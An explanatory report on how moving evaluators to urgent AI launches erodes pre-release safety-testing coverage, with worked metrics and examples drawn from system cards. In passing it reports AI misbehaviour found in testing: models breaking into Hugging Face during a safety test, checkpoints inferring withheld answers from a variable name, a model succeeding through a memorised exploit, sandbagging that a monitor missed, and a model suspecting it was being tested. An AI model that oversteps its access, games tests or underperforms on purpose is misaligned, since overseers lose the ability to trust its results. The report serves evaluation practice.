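# How safety evaluations lose coverage when staff are moved to urgent AI launches

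## What is tested before an AI model is released, and who does the work

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to do so. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, run these evaluations before releasing a model to the public. They check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems, whether it could do AI research with little human help, whether it oversteps its instructions or deceives its users, and whether its safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. When they release a new model, they also publish a system card, a report on the tests and their results.

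Before testing a model, a team draws up an evaluation plan, which lists the checks it intends to complete before a decision such as release. Coverage is the share of planned checks that the team completes, to the planned standard, before the decision they should inform. If a team plans forty checks and finishes thirty in time, its coverage is 75 per cent and its coverage shortfall, the difference between planned and achieved coverage, is 25 percentage points. A check finished a week after the release does not count. Outsiders rarely see the plan, and the system card they do see mostly describes what the team did, with little about what it had planned to do.

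### One model's way to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful model to follow because OpenAI recorded in some detail who tested which version. It had a successor by November, when the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) went through the newer model's card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move on to the next stage.

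OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, run before any internal use, that test whether the model keeps to what people have authorised. OpenAI then restricted internal use for a period before letting staff use the model more widely as a coding agent. It introduced the blocking evaluations after its own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Some evaluators now think release is the wrong deadline for testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a smart misaligned model will do its harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, an evaluation plan has several deadlines, and a company can miss an early one without outsiders finding out.

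OpenAI uses two capability thresholds in biology, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of the four laboratory troubleshooting tests that help assess High. It fell short on all four biological design tests that help assess Critical, one of which involves predicting which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria.

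OpenAI tested Astra's cybersecurity abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored automatically, and had experts try to get the model to exploit hardened browsers and operating systems. An outside firm, Irregular, also tested it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It stayed below the High level in automated AI research, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement.

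The checks for misaligned behaviour included traps, such as a hacking exercise that had an easier but forbidden route to the answer. OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks in simulation. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of these for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Robustness tests covered jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads.

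Testing and deciding are separate jobs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the gathering of evidence "risk analysis" and the judgement on whether the risk is acceptable "risk evaluation", although AI companies use "evaluation" for the testing. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. One outcome, which OpenAI announced shortly before the release, was that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions would at first go only to a group of testers. The people who decide rely on the testers' results, so they learn that a check was not run only if someone tells them.

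### Which version, and in whose hands

Developers save a model many times during training, and testers may get a different saved version, or checkpoint, from the one the public gets. Developers also keep a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines as one without any safeguards. Testers need it because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two configurations with safeguards. Apollo Research had a near-final version. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested a checkpoint with safeguards switched on.

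Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model in two configurations with different safeguards, also reports tests on a mixture of model versions. Experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot (Anthropic's word for a checkpoint), while the automated tests on novel weapons ran on the final one. Anthropic bases its judgement on the release candidate and on the trend across snapshots. A summary passage in the same card seems to place all of these evaluations on the final snapshot, so a reader has to check the version used in each test. Limited expert time probably explains some of the mixture, because an automated test can run again overnight on a newer snapshot, but a panel of virologists cannot repeat its work that quickly.

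Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic reports this for both of its models, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes much the same at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. External evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, do the rest, usually with access the developer grants. Astra's external evaluators included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and Frontier Design Group, which ran an exercise that paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models. Anthropic's own STEM Fellows also helped for the first time, by trying to design a dangerous agent with the model. Anthropic says the external evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions.

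### Why automatic tests still take people

Much of this testing runs automatically, but people have to build it first. For one biology test, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory protocols they had personally used, alter steps that came from publications, and invent three realistic failures for each protocol. After independent review, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve other PhD scientists then took it to give OpenAI a human score to compare with the model's. For three of the newer design tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts on where to set the danger threshold, and it still calls the thresholds preliminary.

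Tests also have to be replaced over time. With Astra, OpenAI retired two biology tests and several cyber tests, and was considering retiring two more biology tests because models may have reached the top of the scale. Replacing tests takes experts' time and sometimes money. Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that to build a harder cyber benchmark, he would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

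Testing also takes staff time for elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability in a test. OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound because more prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out more ability. Elicitation therefore has no natural end, and a team stops when it runs out of time or judges that it has done enough. As a result, completed checks can differ in depth, meaning how thoroughly the team did them. For example, two teams could mark the same test complete, one after a day of elicitation and the other after a month.

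Testing also involves analysing transcripts, the full records of what the model did. In one protein test, OpenAI withheld from the model how many of five candidates would bind to a target. The transcripts showed that some interim checkpoints had inferred the answer from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra also scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of browser exploits, but in one task it failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and succeeded by using a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated and built a new test set from vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data ends. Its staff also reviewed by hand the apparent misses of a monitoring system and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

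Models can review some evaluation transcripts in place of people. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a "lightweight" check in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 evaluation transcripts for refusals and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitor caught almost none of the underperformance. This result is a reason for caution about automated review, though the two cases involved different monitors and models, and OpenAI did not report whether human readers would have done better.

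People also have to interpret unclear results. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, well under the 80 per cent threshold. It had refused many of the questions, and if OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, the score is 90 per cent. Someone has to decide which score to use, based on what the test is for. Anthropic had to interpret conflicting ratings of Mythos 5.1 when two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third gave it a zero. Apollo found low rates of bad behaviour in Astra, which a script would have reported as a pass. But in 41 per cent of samples at one setting, Astra said it suspected it was being tested. Given that and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

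Finally, someone writes the system card, including its comparisons and caveats, and corrects it after release. OpenAI expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests six days after the release, and after nineteen days it replaced Astra's original health scores, which had come from a misconfigured run.

All these jobs depend on evaluator-hours, the working hours that qualified people spend on the evaluation plan. Qualifications matter because a newly hired engineer can run a test suite within days but can't tell whether a virology answer is wrong in a dangerous way. An expert who spends the week in launch meetings contributes no evaluator-hours.

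### Why testing gets thin

Staffing changes can reduce evaluator-hours in two ways. Diversion is moving people temporarily from planned evaluation work to urgent work, such as fixing a product that is about to ship. Turnover is the permanent loss of people from a team, either because they leave or because they transfer permanently. Both may have the same effect on the plan in the week they happen, but a diverted evaluator comes back knowing how the tests work. After turnover, someone has to hire and train a replacement, and the team may lose what the previous evaluator knew about a test's quirks.

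Testing can also become less thorough when no evaluators have been reassigned. The simplest cause is an earlier release date, which gives the same staff fewer days to test. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks.

A shortage of computing power has a similar effect, except that staff have to wait for machines. Larger tests use more computing power and may cost too much to run, even when staff are ready.

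Restricted access mostly affects external evaluators. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run anything large. OpenAI reports that Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it could not see the written reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says the testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". More staff at an evaluation organisation would not lengthen the windows or widen the access.

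A developer may also choose to test less. Anthropic says in both of its system cards that it may omit laborious investigations for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. One example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The biology chapter for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic judged no more capable overall than an existing model, has sections only for automated results, while the chapter for Mythos 5.1 also has a section for human-run evaluations. Omitting such trials is a defensible use of scarce experts, and if they were never planned, coverage has not fallen. But it is hard to distinguish from re-scoping, which is removing or shrinking planned checks so that the plan looks complete although less was tested. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know whether the check was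 ever planned and why it was dropped, and system cards rarely make either clear.

The developer's own document acknowledges that UK AISI was unable to complete its agentic evaluations, in which the model acts over many steps, of whether monitors can catch Astra misbehaving. UK AISI added that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The account gives time as the constraint and does not mention staff at UK AISI or OpenAI, so counting this as a case of diverted staff would be a guess.

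### The claim in three links

The claim that urgent launches reduce safety evaluation coverage has three steps: launch pressure moves evaluators off their planned work, fewer evaluator-hours go to the evaluation plan, and coverage falls. Each step needs its own evidence because one can happen without the next.

Dated reassignments, internal messages or testimony from people who were there can show that launch pressure caused evaluators to be moved. An announcement that one team has merged with another is weaker evidence, since companies reorganise for many reasons. Even a proven move does not show that evaluation lost staff hours, because colleagues may work weekends, a contractor may step in, or the person may have been between projects. Showing that loss would require rotas or time records, which outsiders almost never have.

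Losing staff hours does not always lower coverage. The plan may have had slack, a new tool may have made a test quicker to run, or the team may have completed every check but less thoroughly. Removing checks from the plan also hides the damage, because the team can still complete everything on the revised plan. To show that the reassignment lowered coverage, an investigator needs the plan from before the reassignment, a list of what was complete at the time of the release decision, and a record linking the missing check to the person who would have done it.

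## How a coverage shortfall is measured

Coverage is a fraction, so its value depends on what a team counts as completed and which plan it uses as the denominator. In a hypothetical example, ten evaluators each spend 30 hours a week on an evaluation plan for four weeks, a total of 1,200 hours. The plan has 20 evaluations of 60 hours each, so it uses all of that time. Only two of the evaluators are specialists who can run the four biology evaluations, which take all 240 of their combined hours.

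The company then moves both specialists to an urgent launch for two weeks, which removes 120 hours, or 10 per cent of the planned total. The other eight evaluators finish their 16 evaluations, and the specialists finish two of their four. The team has completed 90 per cent of its planned evaluations but only half of those in biology.

The table gives six measures for this case. Biology evaluations have a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of 1. All 18 evaluations produce results before the release decision, and 12 of them run on the checkpoint the company releases.

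| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | checks completed ÷ checks planned | 18/20 = 90% |
| Risk-weighted coverage | total weight of completed checks ÷ total weight of planned checks | 22/28 = about 79% |
| Coverage by domain | checks completed in a domain ÷ checks planned in that domain | biology 2/4 = 50%; the rest 16/16 = 100% |
| Evaluator-hours | actual hours ÷ planned hours | 1,080/1,200 = 90% |
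| Share finished before the decision | checks finished before the decision ÷ checks planned | 18/20 = 90% |
| Share run on the released checkpoint | checks completed on the released checkpoint ÷ checks planned | 12/20 = 60% |

### What each measure misses

The completion rate is the easiest to collect. Internal auditors, who check an organisation's own controls and report to its board, use a similar figure. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Performance Measurement Tool* (2025) counts an audit as complete once the auditors have issued their final report. But the rate counts every check equally, whatever its size or importance. If the team had listed each of the 16 other evaluations as two smaller ones, it would have completed 34 of 36, or 94 per cent, with the same two biology evaluations missing. A modest plan also makes a high rate easy to reach. A developer that plans five easy tests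 and runs them all scores 100 per cent, even if the model needed thirty.

Risk-weighted coverage gives more important evaluations more weight, then divides the total weight of completed evaluations by the total weight of planned ones. In the example, each biology evaluation has a weight of 3 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so coverage is (2 × 3 + 16 × 1) ÷ (4 × 3 + 16 × 1) = 22 ÷ 28, or 79 per cent. The result changes with the weight w given to each biology evaluation. Coverage is (16 + 2w) ÷ (16 + 4w), which is 90 per cent at a weight of 1 and 64 per cent at 10. A manager who sets the weight after the specialists have left can largely choose the result, so the weights should be set in the original plan.

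*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, offers one possible basis for the weights. It asks developers to state how strongly each evaluation can show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and to say when an evaluation is not core to the safety assessment. Even with good weights, the measure is an average, so very different gaps can produce the same score. A team that finished all its biology evaluations and missed six of the others would also score 22 out of 28.

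Measuring coverage by domain removes that ambiguity, because a finished coding test cannot make up for a missing virology test. However, each domain may contain only a few evaluations, and each biology evaluation in the example moves the figure by 25 points. Companies can also easily redraw domain boundaries. If four of the other completed evaluations are in chemistry and the company reports biology and chemistry together, it has completed six of eight, or 75 per cent. A sensible rule is to draw the boundaries where staff cannot stand in for one another, since that is where moving staff leaves gaps in coverage.

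The hours measure can show a shortfall before the team misses anything. On the day the specialists leave, their manager can work out that biology will have 120 of the 240 hours it needs. *Better KPIs for internal audit*, a guide to performance indicators from the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, recommends that some indicators look ahead so that managers can spot projects that will be short of resources.

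Total hours can mislead if staff can't do each other's work. Suppose the company lends the team two software engineers for 120 hours. The total returns to 1,200, but neither engineer can run a biology evaluation, so biology coverage stays at 50 per cent. Staff also spend some paid hours on work outside the plan, which is why the Institute of Internal Auditors suggests tracking how much of auditors' time goes to audits and how much to other work, such as committees. Even an accurate count of hours predicts coverage poorly, because coverage can fall by more than the hours removed.

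A team can also complete its plan too late. In the example, the specialists could return after the release and finish the last two evaluations in two weeks. The completion rate would rise to 100 per cent, but coverage, which is the share finished before the decision, would stay at 90 per cent. A plan with several deadlines needs a separate coverage figure for each deadline.

This measure counts a result that arrives an hour before the decision the same as one that arrives a month before. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers report how long the safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. In their invented example, testing ends by 23 December, the team spends two weeks in January discussing the results, and the release follows on 25 January. A company can record this by noting the date each result reached the people who decide.

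The last measure in the table shows how much of the evidence comes from the released model. The denominator matters here too, because 12 evaluations are 60 per cent of those planned but 67 per cent of those completed. McCaslin and colleagues point out that earlier snapshots often have weaker capabilities, so a reassuring result on one may not hold for the final model. They want developers that tested only an earlier version to estimate the difference in capability.

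A share of 100 per cent would not be a good target, however. Some tests need a helpful-only version, which companies do not release. External evaluators may get early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that this happened with OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. A useful record therefore shows which snapshot the team used for each test and which safeguards were on.

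### Recording depth

Apart from the hours, all these measures treat a check as either done or not done, so a team that is short of time can easily protect its figures. In the example, the specialists have 120 hours left for four evaluations. Instead of completing two at 60 hours each, they could run all four at 30 hours each. The team would then report 20 out of 20, with full coverage in biology, after doing half the planned work in that domain. To catch this, a company has to record how much work went into each check.

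The number of attempts per task is the simplest thing to record. Evaluators use "pass@k" for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. In five attempts it will solve 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, of the tasks. A team that cut the attempts from five to one would report 20 per cent for the same model. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again in the same way, so the gap is usually smaller.

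How much computing a team lets a model use during a test depends partly on the number of attempts and partly on the limit on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight AI companies, covers both, mentioning pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and flexible token limits in cyber tests.

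Teams can also save time by running only part of a test, which makes the score less certain. If a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 questions and about 14 with 50. With the shorter test, the team might be unable to tell whether the model is above a danger threshold of 70 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of questions used, the number in the full test and the way the team chose the subset, because an unusually hard or easy selection would change the score. They also ask for the number of complete runs.

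Elicitation effort is harder to express as a single number. The example answers in STREAM illustrate what a good record might contain. In them, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. An internal team spends 240 person-hours developing ways around the model's safeguards, and outside specialists spend another 120 on adversarial prompts. The developer also consults subject experts for 40 hours. When the model refuses many questions in one test, the safety team spends 12 more person-hours on that test.

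Hours should appear next to a description of the work, because someone can spend 60 hours repairing a broken test environment and do no elicitation. The description should cover the prompts, the tools and the scaffolding (software around the model that helps it carry out long tasks), because these can affect the score. In an invented example in STREAM, the same model scores 47.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 63.7 per cent when the testers improve the scaffolding, raise the resource limits and keep the best of five answers. STREAM also cites a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues, which found that single techniques of this kind can raise a model's benchmark score to the level of a much larger model.

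Expert hours should be recorded separately, since they are usually the scarcest. For tests that people grade, the record should include how many experts read each answer and how long they took. In another of STREAM's model answers, three graders mark each question without knowing whether a person or an AI model wrote the answer, and spend eight minutes on average. A team that lost two of its three graders could still mark every answer, but it could not see where experts disagree.

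A team can use these records to decide which checks count as complete if the plan set a minimum depth. Suppose the plan required 60 hours for each evaluation, and the specialists spent only 30 on each of the four biology evaluations. Under a strict rule, none of the four counts, so coverage is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent, and biology coverage is zero. If each counts as half, coverage is 90 per cent. The strict rule fits the definition of coverage, which requires the planned standard, but it can undervalue partial work. A company may learn more from four biology evaluations at half depth than from two at full depth and two that never ran. It makes sense to report the strict figure with the depth record beside it.

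The minimum standard of elicitation should depend on the threat rather than on how many staff are free. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) takes this approach for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers that sign the code commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They also commit to telling the AI Office, the EU body that receives their reports, how they elicited the model and what resources their evaluation teams had. If a company reported this fully, the office could see that a biology evaluation had received half its usual hours, even if the completion rate was 100%.

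### Which plan to divide by

If the company now removes the two missing biology evaluations from the plan, it can report full coverage without doing any more testing: 18 out of 18 evaluations, 22 out of 22 when weighted by risk, and two out of two in biology. If it also cuts the budget to match, the hours show no shortfall either, at 1,080 out of 1,080.

A plan revised in good faith can hide a coverage shortfall. A manager who learns that the specialists are leaving may revise the plan to give the team a schedule it can keep. Months later, someone else calculates the completion rate from the latest version of the plan and finds nothing missing.

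Internal audit has the same problem. The Institute of Internal Auditors' list of performance categories includes the percentage of the audit plan, "as adjusted and approved", that auditors complete on time. Requiring approval gives some protection if the approvers understand what they are giving up, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the final percentage.

The company should therefore keep the original, dated plan and use it as the denominator. The date has to fall before the diversion, because a plan that managers write when they already know the specialists will be away may leave out the biology tests from the beginning. The company can still publish a second figure based on the revised plan, as long as the first stands next to it. Every check in the original plan should end up under one of four headings:

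planned = finished on time + finished late + removed + unfinished

In the example, that is 20 = 18 + 0 + 2 + 0. New checks belong in a separate count because the team could otherwise add two quick automated tests and report 20 completed checks against 20 planned ones.

Clinical trials show how a dated plan can be used to measure a shortfall. Before a trial starts, researchers register the outcomes they intend to measure, so that they cannot quietly choose the most flattering ones afterwards. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans. Where possible, it used a protocol that predated the trial or a later one with a change log, and otherwise the archived registry entry. Fifty-eight trials (87 per cent) had discrepancies that the published report did not declare. The trials correctly reported 76 per cent of their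 planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of their secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

*COMPare* covers only six weeks of publications from 2015, but later work found a similar problem. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared the registered and reported primary outcomes of 212 trials and found changes in 104 of them. Only 16 of the 104 reports gave a justification. In 21 of the trials, the researchers kept the outcome but changed its time frame or how they measured it, which is similar to keeping a safety check on the list but making it smaller.

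Researchers still changed their plans after registering them, but registration let outsiders find the changes. In *COMPare*, this took one to seven hours per trial. Outsiders can do the same for an AI company's safety evaluation only if the company shares its original plan.

### When removing a check is justified

A team should sometimes drop a planned test because it is saturated or superseded. A test is saturated when models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them, as may have happened with two of the biology tests that OpenAI ran on Astra. A test is superseded when a better one covers the same threat. Running either kind would take hours that the team could use elsewhere.

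An easy test is useful mainly because a low score can rule out a danger. Once models score near the top, the test can no longer do that, and the company needs a harder one for the same threat. Retiring the old test is then justified, but if no replacement is ready, the threat has no test. The company can show this gap by listing threats as well as tests in its plan, and by counting a replacement in the old test's place only if the team finished it before the decision.

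The EU code allows another kind of reduction, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must bring no materially different risk scenario, and it must score no higher than the older one on the relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, and it must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Under these rules, the reason for a reduction is written down, so someone can check it and reverse the reduction if necessary.

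Concealment means removing a check and letting readers believe that the team completed the whole plan. In a more ordinary case, a company drops a check because it lacks staff and says so openly, which is still a coverage shortfall but not concealment. Goldacre and colleagues treated openly declared changes as correct reporting and did not judge whether the reasons were good. For safety evaluations, both the disclosure and the reason matter, since a company can declare a change it had no good reason to make or fail to mention one that was justified.

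The most useful record is a change log for the evaluation plan, with the date of each change, the reason, the person who approved it and any replacement. Each reason should be checkable against earlier evidence. If the reason is saturation, earlier models should already have scored near the top. If it is a better test, that test should exist and the team should have run it. Staff rotas show whether a change closely followed a staff move. If managers removed two biology evaluations the day after both biologists left, and nobody had questioned those tests before, the staffing change is the likelier explanation. The timing alone would not prove it, because a review of the tests could have been due that week.

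Investigators would also need the log of test runs, to see whether the team had already started the check when managers removed it. If the test never ran, nobody knows what it would have found. If it ran and then disappeared from the plan, a staff shortage cannot explain why the company left out a result it already had, and somebody may have disliked that result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, gives some grounds for this suspicion. It describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which omitted outcomes were strongly associated with negative findings.

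Developers that sign the EU code already have to keep some of these records. When they update a model report, they must include a change log with the date and reasons, but the log would not show a check that managers removed from the plan before the report's first version. Measure 10.1 of the code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires signatories to keep, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, detailed descriptions of the evaluations they conducted. It also requires them to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment. These ought to include a decision to drop half the biology evaluations, although a company could argue that it was routine scheduling.

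Some companies will not want to publish their plans, because a detailed list of biological tests could help people who intend harm. They could deposit a dated copy with a government institute instead. McCaslin and colleagues suggest something similar for the results that would change a company's conclusions about risk. In their invented example, the developer sends its criteria for a higher risk level to UK AISI and its American counterpart before testing begins. If the deposited plan listed four biology evaluations and the system card described two, the institute could ask the company about the other two.

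## How lost hours become missing evaluations

When moving staff causes a shortfall in evaluation coverage, the first step is that someone senior considers another task more urgent than the evaluation plan. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he moved resources to the chatbot and wanted staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Urges Code Red ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that he also encouraged temporary transfers between teams. Neither outlet mentions safety evaluators, so the episode illustrates only the first step.

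The people who move are likely to be those with the most useful skills, because an emergency leaves no time to train anyone. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) describes a case at a large American maker of recreational products. The company added "Project X" late to its launches for the year, after another project ran into technical trouble. It assigned its best developers, but at first they had too little time for the project and rushed the early work. Prototypes later revealed serious flaws. For the last few months the developers worked almost non-stop and carried parts to the testing stations by hand, while senior managers sent extra resources. The product launched on time. At an AI company, an evaluator who knows how a model fails would be an obvious person to call when a product misbehaves just before its launch.

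Work that depends on the missing people then stops. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, three specialist teams at Anthropic tested the model and summarised their findings in a report. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report before it went to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety framework. If the biology specialists in such a process leave halfway through, the reviewers have to wait for them or review an incomplete report.

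The release date usually stays the same. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, quotes a project manager: "Around here the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch." Project X could not slip without disrupting other products the company had designed to fit it. AI models have no annual season and few such dependencies, so their release dates should be easier to move, but a company that delays can still lose customers if a rival launches first.

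A team with fewer hours and a fixed date has to drop, shrink or postpone some checks. Dropping a check lowers the completion rate, shrinking it reduces depth, and postponing it lowers the share finished before the release decision. Postponed work can be hard to classify. Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It prepared the one for Opus 4.6 but published it only after the launch, so outsiders could not read it in time, though the people who decided on the release may have.

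### Scarce skills and set-up time

The team of ten in the earlier example loses 10 per cent of its hours but half of its biology evaluations when its two biology specialists leave for two weeks. If two of the other eight left instead, the team would still miss two evaluations, but it could choose which two of the 16 to skip.

Software engineers measure this dependence with the truck factor. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, define it as the smallest number of developers who would have to quit or be hit by a truck to halt a project. The biology evaluations in the example have a truck factor of two, or one if each specialist understands only their own tests. According to research cited in *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021), most open-source projects do not survive when their truck-factor developers leave and nobody replaces them.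 A company can hire replacements, so its biology evaluations are more likely to stall than to end.

The truck factor is hard to estimate. Avelino and colleagues checked their results by surveying developers of 67 software systems. Developers at least partly agreed with the list of main authors in 84 per cent of valid answers, but with the estimated truck factor in only 53 per cent. Estimates based only on who wrote the code can also exaggerate the danger, because people learn from reviewing each other's work. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites studies at Google and Microsoft in which code review doubled the number of files that developers knew. An evaluator who has reviewed a colleague's biology test may be able to run it again, but probably couldn't judge a surprising result.

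Fixed preparation time increases the loss of testing. Suppose that 20 of the 60 hours for each biology evaluation go on preparation, such as building the test environment and agreeing on how to grade answers. If the specialists try to keep all four evaluations by spending 30 hours on each, each still needs 20 hours of preparation. That leaves 10 hours for testing instead of 40, so halving the hours cuts testing by three quarters.

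The timing of the absence also matters. If the specialists are away in weeks two and three, each has 30 hours before the interruption and 30 after it, just enough for one 60-hour evaluation. But if each needs 10 hours on returning to remember where things stood and repeat a few runs on a newer checkpoint, only 50 useful hours remain. If they work separately, neither finishes, and coverage falls to 80 per cent instead of 90. If they pool their time, they finish one evaluation and coverage is 85 per cent. A good handover note would save some of the relearning, but a specialist called away urgently may not have time to write one.

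### Losing someone for two weeks or for good

Over a four-week plan, a temporary absence can do as much damage as a permanent departure. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) treats the loss of truck-factor developers as a special case of turnover. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) reports on interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies. The researchers found that developers who left temporarily had the same impact as those who left for good, because in both cases the experts were missing when new problems came up.

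If one specialist spends two weeks on an urgent launch, the team loses 60 hours, or one evaluation. It loses more if the specialist resigns after the release. Suppose the post stays vacant for 12 weeks and the replacement works at half speed for another 12. The team loses 12 × 30 = 360 hours during the vacancy and 12 × 15 = 180 hours during the slow start, for a total of 540 hours, or nine evaluations.

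These losses are easy to overlook because they build up over 24 weeks, or six four-week plans. The team misses two evaluations in each of the first three plans and one in each of the next three. Someone who reads the results for a single model would never see all nine missing evaluations together.

The 540 hours don't include the time that other staff spend on the change. *Please do not go* (2024), a study of turnover among software engineers, notes that colleagues take over the leaver's duties and become overloaded, and that output returns to normal only once the replacement is fully productive. The remaining biology specialist also has to train the newcomer for five hours a week over 12 weeks. That takes another 60 hours, enough for one evaluation, and raises the number lost from nine to ten. During this period, biology has 160 hours per four-week plan (100 from the specialist and 60 from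 the newcomer) instead of the usual 240. That is enough for two evaluations, with 40 hours left over. Without the training, there would be time for three. A leaver who stays available for questions can reduce the time lost.

Training also limits how much a company can gain by adding people at the last minute. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need time to become productive, and experienced staff have to stop their own work to teach them. Coordination also gets harder. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so growing from ten people to twelve raises the number of pairs from 45 to 66. Some work also cannot usefully be split between more people.

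If one of two biology specialists is away for the last two weeks before the release, the company might send two biologists from its research staff to help the other. In the first week, each newcomer might contribute five useful hours and take up ten of the specialist's 30. Together the three would do 20 hours of useful work, compared with 30 if the specialist worked alone. In the second week, each newcomer might contribute 15 hours and need only five of the specialist's, which makes 50. The company would gain 10 hours over the two weeks, but it would lose 10 if only one week were left. Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification", and it applies much less when people arrive early or get a separate job that needs little explanation.

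### Why a small loss can cause a long wait

Evaluators also get unplanned work. A new checkpoint needs a second run, a grading script breaks, or a reviewer asks for a result by a different method. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps explain why a team that coped well with this work can fall far behind after losing a few people.

The simplest model, M/M/1, has one server, which here represents the whole team. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate λ. The team handles them one at a time in order of arrival, at an average rate μ when it is busy. The time each request takes follows an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. The queue can grow to any length, and no request is withdrawn.

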